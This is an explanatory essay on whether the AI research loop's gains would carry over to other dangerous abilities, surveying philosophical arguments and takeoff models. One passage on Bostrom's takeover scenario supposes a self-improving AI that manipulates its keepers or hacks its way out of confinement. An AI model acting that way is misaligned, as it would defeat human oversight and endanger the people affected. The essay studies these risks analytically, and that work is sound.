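# Whether Gains from Automated AI Research Carry Over to Other Dangerous Abilities

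## The AI research loop and the three ways its gains could spread

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, such as writing training code, choosing experiments and collecting data. The leading AI companies now give a growing share of that work to their own AI systems. A better system may do better AI R&D, which would in turn produce a better system. This feedback is the AI research loop. Some researchers think it could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months.

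Most of the harms people fear from an intelligence explosion require abilities other than AI R&D. In September 2026, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others published a paper on the prospect. GovAI's summary of it, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists dangers including AI-enabled pandemics, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and systems that permanently escape human control. A system that could only write excellent training code would cause none of these. It would also need to know biology, break into computers, or get people to do things for it. Spillover is improvement in abilities outside AI R&D that results from the AI research loop, and informed people disagree about how much of it to expect.

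### What AI R&D consists of

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, neural networks that produce text and computer code. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which studies how far AI could improve on a fixed stock of chips, attributes progress to two sources. The first is more computation, usually with more data. For example, GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working code, while GPT-2's text was mostly incoherent. The second is better software, which covers nearly everything else a researcher can change.

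Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A model that can correctly finish the sentence "The capital of France is" has learned some geography. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A reinforcement learning environment is an automatically scored task on which a model practises, such as a broken program with tests that pass only after a correct repair. The training recipe is the full set of choices behind a model: its architecture, the optimiser that adjusts it, the mixture of data, the schedule and the reinforcement learning tasks.

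Researchers can improve the recipe without making the model any larger. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less computation. Forethought cites an OpenAI estimate that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months over 2012–2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Sample efficiency, by contrast, is how little data or practice a system needs to learn a new task. A program that reaches a given score at an Atari game after half as much play as its predecessor has twice the sample efficiency.

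Some gains come from improving the agent harness without changing the model. The harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. For example, it can let the model run the code it has just written, read the error message and try again.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research roughly between two jobs. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, build simulated environments and assemble datasets. The engineering work has proved easier to automate.

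### Once round the loop

Suppose an AI laboratory has a model that programs well, and a researcher there suspects that the next model would learn more from the same amount of computation if it were trained on a different mixture of data. She describes the idea to the current model, which writes the code for a small trial and the tests for evaluating it. Agents (copies of the model running inside a harness) launch several variants, fix one that crashes, and tabulate the results. The researcher then chooses which variant to try at a larger scale. If the gain holds up, the team adds the change to the recipe for the next model, along with other improvements found in the same months.

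The main training run comes next, perhaps on reinforcement learning environments that the older model wrote. The team tests the new model and starts using it inside the company, often before releasing it to the public. It makes fewer mistakes than its predecessor and can handle longer tasks, so the same staff can run more experiments before the next training run. The next generation should arrive sooner, be better, or both.

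OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure at any stage, whether in the evaluations, the infrastructure or the final merging of ideas, can hold up the whole loop. Research might still accelerate because only thousands of people work on frontier AI R&D, and a company that copies software and runs it in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more, according to the paper that GovAI summarises. But returns diminish as researchers use up the easy improvements, computation for experiments is limited, and training runs take months. Forethought's researchers think the feedback would probably outpace diminishing returns, but they base this on a simple economic model and efficiency data that they call hard to measure.

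Toner and colleagues describe several courses the loop could take. Productivity might multiply until people no longer take part in the process, or automation might yield diminishing gains, so that capabilities level off. If only some stages of the process speed up, the slow stages could limit the overall pace, as described by Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. Or people might keep finding new kinds of contribution that machines cannot yet make. Takeoff models quantify such possibilities by estimating how fast AI would advance once it does AI R&D.

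### How far automation has got

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

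On 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That ratio measures how much work was handed to agents, which does not directly show how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

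All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they can easily count code and experiments but struggle to interpret the counts, and that their computing power grew over the same period. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

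The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks, or standardised tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training.

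METR's estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details would show competitors how to go faster.

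Even so, the finding is relevant to a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up progress to twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that she thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

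This evidence is limited as a guide to spillover because METR's speed-up holds for well-defined tasks, mostly ones with clear answers. An index built on such tasks could climb quickly while ability at negotiation or running a company barely improved. In March, before METR's report, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mainly benchmarks, might not reflect real-world automation or capture its wider consequences. The research loop does seem to be operating, with people still involved, but how far its gains spread is a separate question.

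### If the loop works, what follows elsewhere?

If AI systems come to do nearly all AI R&D, and each generation does it better than the last, how much better would they become at hacking, persuasion, strategy or action in the physical world, and how soon? A person can be sure that this loop will work and still doubt that it would bring large gains in these other abilities. Toner and colleagues think companies could conceivably automate AI R&D fully and still lack the data to make the resulting systems useful in other sectors.

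In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. According to its report, some participants found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI R&D would have a broad set of abilities and succeed at many other tasks. Others believed that AI R&D skill alone would fall far short of this, and that each new domain would require costly data collection and adaptation. They disagreed largely about sample efficiency, meaning how much data an AI needs to learn a skill, and serial experimentation, meaning learning from trials that must be run in order because each depends on the result of the last. If the sceptics are right, there would be a delay between laboratories becoming highly automated and large effects outside them, and governments might use that time to respond.

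The report doesn't give the number of participants on each side, and because they were invited, their views may not be representative. The disagreement also predates the figures above, and the rise in automation since then has done little to settle it because those figures describe work inside the laboratories.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar assumption about how skills spread when they interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a path on which models master coding first and AI research later, and one thought that a model really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at research. The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics tended to be more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers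 at leading companies. The sample is small (182 people were invited) and was recruited partly through personal referrals.

AI research is closely related to coding. Gains could also spread to less related abilities, such as biology or persuasion, in three ways, which require different amounts of resources.

In skill transfer, training a model to do AI R&D also makes it better at other tasks. This route takes the least work of the three because no one has to do anything further. Hacking is the natural example, since repairing research code and finding a flaw to exploit require much the same understanding of how a large program behaves and where it fails. OpenAI later said that on 7 August 2026 it tightened security around Astra, a model its researchers were then using in experiments, because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Such evidence is consistent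 with skill transfer but doesn't prove it, because a company can also train a model directly on security tasks. The jaggedness of AI systems counts against skill transfer in general, since they are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. At the time of the CSET workshop, models could finish in 30 minutes some well-chosen tasks that would have taken an accomplished researcher hours, but they still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard.

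In method transfer, an algorithm or training recipe that researchers find in one field also improves systems trained in another. Deep learning is the large-scale example, since the same basic idea of training very deep neural networks on a great deal of data has worked for image recognition, translation and the game of Go. But if someone found a better optimiser for language models, a laundry-folding system would not benefit until its developers adopted the optimiser, trained the system again and supplied data about laundry.

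Redirected research means setting automated researchers to work on another field, its data and its training tasks. It takes the most effort of the three ways and assumes the least about how general the models are. An employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. He or others could ask the same tools for environments in which a model practises negotiating contracts or steering a simulated robot arm. Someone would have to choose to do that, and then find an automatic score that tracks success in a real negotiation or on a real factory floor. Code is easy to score because tests either pass or fail.

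## How the philosophical argument joins self-improvement to other abilities

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of the argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good's definition excludes a machine that surpasses people only at designing machines, so his version doesn't address whether gains in that ability carry over to others.

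Good had joined self-improvement to other abilities, and the philosopher David Chalmers separated them in *The Singularity* (2010). He wanted an argument that would still work if there is no single property called intelligence, so he replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, because a system with more G is at least proportionally better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity "that we care about". His example of G is programming ability, and H might be some particular kind of reasoning.

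If G stands for skill at AI R&D, and H for hacking or persuasion, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build a system with more G than they have themselves.
2. Each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G.
3. No disaster, shortage, ban or lack of interest stops people or AI systems from using these abilities.
4. Therefore G rises far beyond the human level.
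5. Large enough increases in G bring increases in H.
6. Therefore H also rises far beyond the human level.

Lines 1 to 4 describe the AI research loop, and line 5, the correlation premise, extends its gains to other abilities. The argument needs this premise because most of the abilities people care about do not amplify themselves. Becoming better at persuading people, for example, does not in itself make a system better at building persuasive systems. Chalmers mentions the capacities to do science, create weapons, take over the world and bring about peace, and concludes that we can expect an explosion in such capacities only to the extent that they correlate with a self-amplifying one.

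### What the correlation premise claims

Chalmers writes that certain small increases in H "can always be produced by large enough increases in ...". He calls the formal version of this relation loose tracking. For every level y of H, there is some level x of G such that any system of the relevant type with G above x also has H above y. For line 2, he uses a stronger relation, strict tracking, under which a system with twice as much G as another must be at least twice as good at creating systems with G.

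Unlike ordinary correlation, which is only a tendency, loose tracking allows no exceptions within the type of system and no ceiling on H. If H = 1 − 1/G, for example, every increase in G raises H, and a plot of the two would show a perfectly regular relationship, but H never gets past 1. The premise fails for such an ability however high G goes.

The premise is also weak because it sets no speed for the growth of H. Suppose each generation of systems has 10% more G than the last. Chalmers supposes, for illustration, that a 100-fold rise in H requires a 1,000-fold rise in G, which would take 73 generations, compared with 49 for a 100-fold rise in G. But if H grew as the logarithm of G, so that H is 1 when G is 10 and 2 when G is 100, a rise in H from 1 to 100 would take about 2,400 generations, and G would still loosely track H. Chalmers's statement that G will explode "and H will explode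 with it" therefore needs a closer link between G and H than the one he formally assumes, at least if the explosion in H is to be fast.

His case for the premise is short. He thinks it "not unreasonable" that programming ability will correlate with various reasoning abilities, and he finds a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He offers no measurements and calls the extent of the correlations a substantive open question. He also warns that measures that correlate with certain capacities in humans may not in artificial systems.

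Chalmers then makes the premise easier to satisfy in two ways. The correlation needs to hold only within some type of system, such as one family of architectures. G also does not need to correlate with H itself, as long as it correlates with H′, the capacity to create systems that have H. For example, an unhappy designer might still be able to design happy systems. He suspects that enough correlations of either kind will hold to make any explosion interesting.

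The H′ version is much easier to believe, but it describes a different process. A system could be very bad at persuasion and still be able to build a persuasive system. Persuasive ability would then not improve until a person or an AI decided to build one. Chalmers notes that the designers must choose to use the capacity. In AI R&D terms, the direct correlation between G and H is skill transfer, and the H′ version is mostly redirected research.

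The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited commentaries on the article, and Chalmers's 2012 reply, also titled *The Singularity*, responded to 26 of them. He restated the argument in its original form, which uses "intelligence" for both G and H and so leaves the correlation premise unstated. He said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, which corresponds to line 2, but he did not return to the correlation premise.

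### How a correlation can break

Suppose a person's programming score is the sum of general schooling and practice at programming, and their persuasion score is the sum of the same schooling and practice at persuasion. Schooling and the two kinds of practice vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between the two scores is then 0.5, so if all we know about someone is that she is 20 points above average at programming, our best guess is that she is 10 points above average at persuasion.

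If someone's programming score rises by 200 points, the rule that worked for the population predicts a 100-point gain in persuasion. If all 200 points came from practice at programming, persuasion doesn't improve, because schooling was the only link between the two abilities. If they all came from schooling, persuasion also rises by 200. The original population's scores would look the same in either case.

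Pocket calculators are an example of the first outcome. People who are quick at arithmetic are often good at other mathematics, but a calculator is quicker than any of them and can't prove a theorem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about intelligence tests in *Superintelligence* (2014). People with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to do well in many demanding jobs. But if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would not know what it could do, since it might just have a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions.

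Correlations between abilities across past AI systems are open to the same doubt. Newer language models have tended to beat older ones at many things, but their developers also gave them more computation, more text and practice on more kinds of task, any of which could be the shared cause.

The example does not refute the correlation premise. Some of what an AI research loop produces may act like schooling. For instance, a better optimiser used in pre-training could help a model learn everything in its training text. Reinforcement learning on thousands of coding tasks looks more like practice at programming, though it might also teach habits that are useful elsewhere, such as checking one's work. The amount of spillover depends on the mixture. The correlation need hold for only one type of system, say large models pre-trained on general text, but that same type must also be able to amplify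 itself. If narrower systems were faster at improving AI, the explosion might happen in systems for which the correlation is weak.

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who commented on Chalmers's article, complained that Chalmers avoids saying what intelligence is. The omission was deliberate, since the section that introduces G and H is titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". Hutter's preferred definition, which he developed with Shane Legg, is roughly an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition can be stated mathematically, but it would not settle how far gains spread. If half of 100 equally weighted environments were software tasks, an agent that improved from 40% to 100% on those tasks and stayed at 40% on everything else would raise its average from 40% to 70%. Its measured intelligence would rise a great deal without any improvement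 in persuasion. Takeoff models that summarise AI ability in a single index have the same problem.

Hutter's complaint has more force against H. Nobody can check whether G tracks a capacity for strategy or persuasion without some way of measuring that capacity, and Chalmers proposes none. In his reply, Chalmers agreed with Hutter on a related point, that it is hard to distinguish a faster system from a more intelligent one. He suggested that people could stipulate which improvements count as intelligence. This seems fine for a general argument, but forecasting what an AI could do to a bank's computers requires a way to measure hacking ability.

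### Acquiring the missing abilities

In the "Cognitive superpowers" chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected that an early self-improving system, which he calls a seed AI, would be good at mathematics, programming and computer science research but might lack many skills that come naturally to people. He argued that this imbalance need not last, because a system with enough skill at improving intelligence could develop whatever other abilities it needed, including empathy and political acumen. His case therefore does not rest on a correlation between abilities.

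*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists the six abilities that Bostrom considered most important for an AI trying to take control of the world. They are intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. On Bostrom's account, intelligence amplification can lead to all the others. He also thought an AI might start from a different ability. For example, a system superb at strategy might manoeuvre human programmers into improving it.

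This is redirected research in which the AI itself does the redirecting. Bostrom's argument requires that an AI highly skilled at AI research could build social skill when it wanted to, from whatever data and feedback it could get. The argument would hold even if skill at AI R&D had no correlation with social skill. Bostrom describes such abilities as within the system's "indirect reach", meaning that the system could eventually obtain them, but he doesn't specify when.

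The order of events in Bostrom's takeover scenario makes the assumption more demanding. The AI develops the other superpowers during the phase of recursive self-improvement, while people may still be confining it to an isolated computer. Afterwards, it may manipulate its keepers into connecting it to the internet, or hack its way out. It would therefore have to become better at manipulation than all of humanity before having much contact with people outside the project. That might be possible if it could learn enough from existing text or by practising on sufficiently accurate simulations of people, but Bostrom does not show that either would work. Hacking is an easier case, because an isolated computer can run copies of much of the software that the AI would later attack.

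Bostrom also left open whether an AI could have one superpower for long without the others. He could imagine an engineering AI that designs molecular machines and has no other skills. But he suspected that real technology research might require many abilities, such as understanding what users want, anticipating how a design will behave in use and dealing with unexpected faults. The same might be true of AI R&D. If research at the highest level includes guessing which problems matter, managing other agents and explaining results, the loop would have to produce some strategic and social skill to keep going. That would be a reason to expect more skill transfer than the programming example suggests, but only up to the level that AI research requires.

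Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that automated AI R&D could lead to very broad abilities, but doubted that they would come from a single self-improving agent. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) observes that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that can be automated. Automating them makes AI technology improve recursively. This produces a growing set of services, each a system that performs some kind of task, and one of the services is developing new services. He concludes that a comprehensive set of services can provide what people usually expect from a general system.

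Drexler's full report for the Future of Humanity Institute presents language translation as a service that could become superintelligent and still be safe. The systems that develop it might become better every month at designing neural networks, and the translator would become better at translating, but neither would learn to hack unless someone developed that ability. In a talk transcribed as Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler also said that developers would seize on any advance in learning techniques and build it into a wider and wider range of services. This is method transfer, followed by redirected research where a new service needs its own development.

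Drexler's account is therefore a weak reply to the fear that the loop's gains will spread. It weakens the step from self-improvement to a single agent with every ability, but the abilities would still exist. The same machinery that produces a translation service could produce a hacking service for a criminal or a government. The account does leave room for human choice, because developers decide which services to build and can refuse. But development may not stay so piecemeal. Companies have found it convenient to sell one large language model that can translate, write code and give advice, and such a model may pick up abilities that nobody asked for. Drexler's services approach comprehensiveness over time, as with Bostrom's indirect reach, and he gives no general reason to expect them to cover every field quickly.

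### Accumulated content or general insight

Economist Robin Hanson objects more fundamentally that there may be no general ability to amplify. In a passage quoted in Miles Brundage's *Superintelligence review*, he argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being better at many mental tasks. On this view, a person or machine becomes more intelligent by acquiring many good parts, and improving one leaves most of the others unchanged. Hanson also points out that innovation is usually spread over many people and organisations, which is a reason to doubt that one AI project could get ahead of everyone else.

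Hanson had argued this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in a series of posts in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson held that most of a mind's power comes from its content, the large stock of knowledge and specialised methods it has accumulated. He thought new insights into the general design of minds were rare and added less. Yudkowsky thought a small number of such insights could make an enormous difference, and that a system with a better design could acquire its own content quickly. He cited human evolution as evidence, since human brains are built much like those of other apes, yet people have landed on the Moon even though evolution never selected anyone for building rockets. Yudkowsky later recast the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one about rates of growth, asking how much further cognitive ability a mind gains by reinvesting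 the ability it already has.

The human case is less decisive than it looks. People 20,000 years ago had stone axes and brains much like ours. Since then, the main change has been growth in what people know and can teach one another. Bostrom attributes human dominance to brains that let us transmit culture more efficiently, and one participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* asked why this should be credited to general intelligence rather than to specific improvements in storing and communicating information. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide also quotes, notes that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Even so, other apes don't accumulate knowledge as people do, so some change in the brain must have come first.

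Language models give some support to both positions. A fairly simple general method, applied at great scale, lets a model absorb in a single training run much of what people have written, which is much faster than Hanson's picture of gradual accumulation would suggest. But billions of people produced that content, and the method would have achieved little without it. If Hanson is right about the rest, spillover should be large in fields where people have written down most of what matters, and small in fields where the knowledge lies in practice, private records or experiments that no one has yet done. An automated researcher could still gather the missing content, but only field by field.

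The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raised a related objection in his commentary on Chalmers, *Brain in a vat cannot break out*. The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain kept alive without a body. Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on having a body and interacting with a rich environment, so a program improving itself in isolation would not get far. He added that such a program would lack values, which also come from an environment, and that this would slow any intelligence explosion until it levelled off.

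Chalmers answered that developers can build embodiment in, by giving an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating a physical and cultural environment for it. This is a good answer to the claim that embodied AI is impossible, but it gives much less support to the claim that embodied skills will arrive quickly, since robots move at the speed of physical objects and people take time to reply. Chalmers could set this aside because he was defending a conclusion about centuries. In the same reply, he allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment when estimating how long it might take to emulate a human brain. An intelligence explosion that took months would be too short for even a small fraction of that, unless simulation could replace most of the practice, and a simulation can teach only what its makers have reproduced accurately.

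## How takeoff models get from automated AI research to all other tasks

Chalmers could state the link between self-improvement and other abilities as a premise, but estimating how many years will separate automated AI research from AI that beats people at nearly everything requires putting a number on that link. Some takeoff models do this, while others forecast only AI research. Models that include the link usually represent it with a single parameter or definition, which has much less evidence behind it than the equations for the research loop.

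Most of these models share an equation that economists use to describe how research produces ideas. In its simplest form, for AI, it is

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, or how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computation. R is research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The growth rate of software is R × S^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the research staff stays the same size, software will be growing half as fast by the time S has quadrupled. When AI systems do the research, R grows along with S, and progress speeds up if R grows by a larger factor than S^β.

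S describes AI software in general. To say anything about hacking or persuasion, a modeller has to connect S to those abilities.

### One scale for every task

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, connected automated AI research to all other tasks through a quantity called effective training compute. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) and its accompanying model define this as the computation used in the largest training run multiplied by software efficiency. A run of 10^30 operations with algorithms 100 times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10^32.

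Davidson then assumes that effective training compute determines what share of all cognitive tasks AI can do. His median guess is that training AI to do virtually all of them would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Training AI to do 20% would take 10,000 times fewer, and he interpolates between the two points. If the interpolation is even on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points, so a model trained with 10^34 operations could do 60% of tasks.

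In these models, automated researchers improve software efficiency, which increases effective compute, and more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks in law, medicine and marketing as well as in programming. The models therefore need no separate mechanism for gains in AI R&D to carry over to other abilities. In Chalmers's terms, every ability tracks the self-amplifying one, at a rate that the modeller has fixed in advance.

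The definitions also account for part of the step from AI research to other tasks. Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's decision about which pipe to replace counts, but turning the wrench does not. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He says AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and changes to workflow would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year once it made them a priority. A system can therefore meet this definition while still needing up to a year of adaptation to a new field.

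Davidson allows for AI R&D to be automated sooner than the rest of the economy. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI R&D, speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. AI would then already be accelerating its own development as it moved into other jobs. Assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI would go from doing 20% of tasks to 100% in under three years. For AI R&D tasks alone, his estimate was about 30%, measured from the earlier date when AI could do 20% of those tasks.

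Davidson recognized that a single scale might mislead. AI might do well early on at tasks with plentiful data or easily checked answers, and lag far behind on tasks that require training over long periods or transferring skills from simulation to the real world. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. Davidson noted that most of his evidence for a small gap between 20% and 100% automation, such as the comparison of chimpanzee and human brains, treats intelligence as one-dimensional and so ignores this problem. His model can represent it only by widening the gap, which treats a field with almost no usable data as one that needs more effective compute.

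Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model extends a scale of this kind to the whole economy. Investment pays for the compute to train and run AI systems, more capable systems automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The key relation is again between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. But tasks can only partly replace one another, so the ones left to people limit total output. GATE has no separate step from AI R&D to general ability because its scale covers general tasks from the start.

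### Models that stop at AI research

Two years after his takeoff report, Davidson wrote Forethought's study of a software intelligence explosion with Daniel Eth. Its equations leave out other tasks. The study starts once AI systems can replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. If software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips, research effort R is proportional to software efficiency S. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(1−β), which rises over time if β is below 1. Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this simple version r is 1/β, so the growth rate rises if r is above 1.

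Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimates that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. If the first took a month, infinitely many doublings would take about nine months in total, although software would reach its limits before then. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

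These takeoff models don't measure any ability outside AI R&D. Forethought's researchers bring in other abilities when they convert efficiency gains into years of AI progress. They estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before hitting effective limits, and they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress because effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. But in an ordinary year, developers also license text, build reinforcement learning environments and pay specialists to write examples for many fields, and some of a model's gains in law or medicine come from this work. Ten times the effective compute without comparable new material might produce gains in fewer fields than an ordinary year does. Eth and Davidson do count techniques for obtaining data as software, but the amount of data available differs greatly between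 fields.

Efficiency also rises at different rates in different fields. In the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected, training efficiency doubled every 25 days for the video game Dota, far faster than for image recognition or language models. They gave most weight to language models and settled on a doubling time of about six months. This is sensible if language models are going to do the research, but it is weak evidence of the pace in a field that relies on other kinds of system.

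Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, objects to summarising research ability in one number at all. As Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out, such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. If A is the level of AI technology, the equations are

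capability = 1 − A^(−μ)

efficiency = c × A^η

A larger μ makes the tasks left to people shrink faster, and a larger η lets each chip do more automated research for a given advance in A. Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1. Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that only people can do, and capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22), and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

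Tadepalli's tasks are all AI research tasks, and he estimates the growth of capability from tests of software and research work. Still, his distinction between efficiency and capability helps in thinking about spillover. Better efficiency makes everything a model can already do cheaper, including any hacking. Capability depends on the task, and the share of negotiation or laboratory biology that AI can handle might grow at a quite different rate from the share of AI research. A model of general takeoff that followed his approach would need a separate μ for each field.

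Thomas Kwa's research note for METR also stays with AI R&D. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, which Kwa wanted to simplify. Its two equations are

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C×S) − log E_half))

L is human labour, C is computation and f is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and computation. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation from there. Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do and that those tasks limit the speed of research. Human labour is therefore twice as productive when AI can do half the tasks, and 100 times as productive when it can do 99% of them.

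The results depend heavily on v. By the formula, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for v and about a 240-million-fold increase at the slow end. His median date for 99% automation of AI R&D is in 2032. He built the model in about 15 hours and calls the parameter values educated guesses.

The model has no milestone for general ability, and Kwa says that it forecasts when AI research becomes automated and leaves out the takeoff afterwards. In his commentary, he expects research output to reach 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035 and writes that this is "clearly transformative AI". He may well be right, but the equations give only the quantity of AI research. The conclusion that this much research would transform everything else rests on a judgement that the model does not represent.

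### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model includes the step from automated AI research to other tasks. Earlier compute-based models, such as Davidson's and GATE, also continue past full automation of AI R&D, but the Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that their developers don't claim to model that period well. The Project's model, released in December 2025, has three stages.

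The forecast begins with time horizons, METR's measure of the length of software task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. The forecasters extrapolate these to an automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The next stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. That stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes human researchers obsolete. The last stage continues to top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence.

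In this model, research effort is taste multiplied by how fast the company can run experiments, and it feeds into the growth equation above. Once AI has automated coding, the supply of chips limits the number of experiments, so any further acceleration has to come from better taste. Taste grows as a power of effective compute, E^m. If m is larger than β, progress accelerates from better taste alone, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so without new chips or better coding, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Progress accelerates from taste alone in 38% of the simulations.

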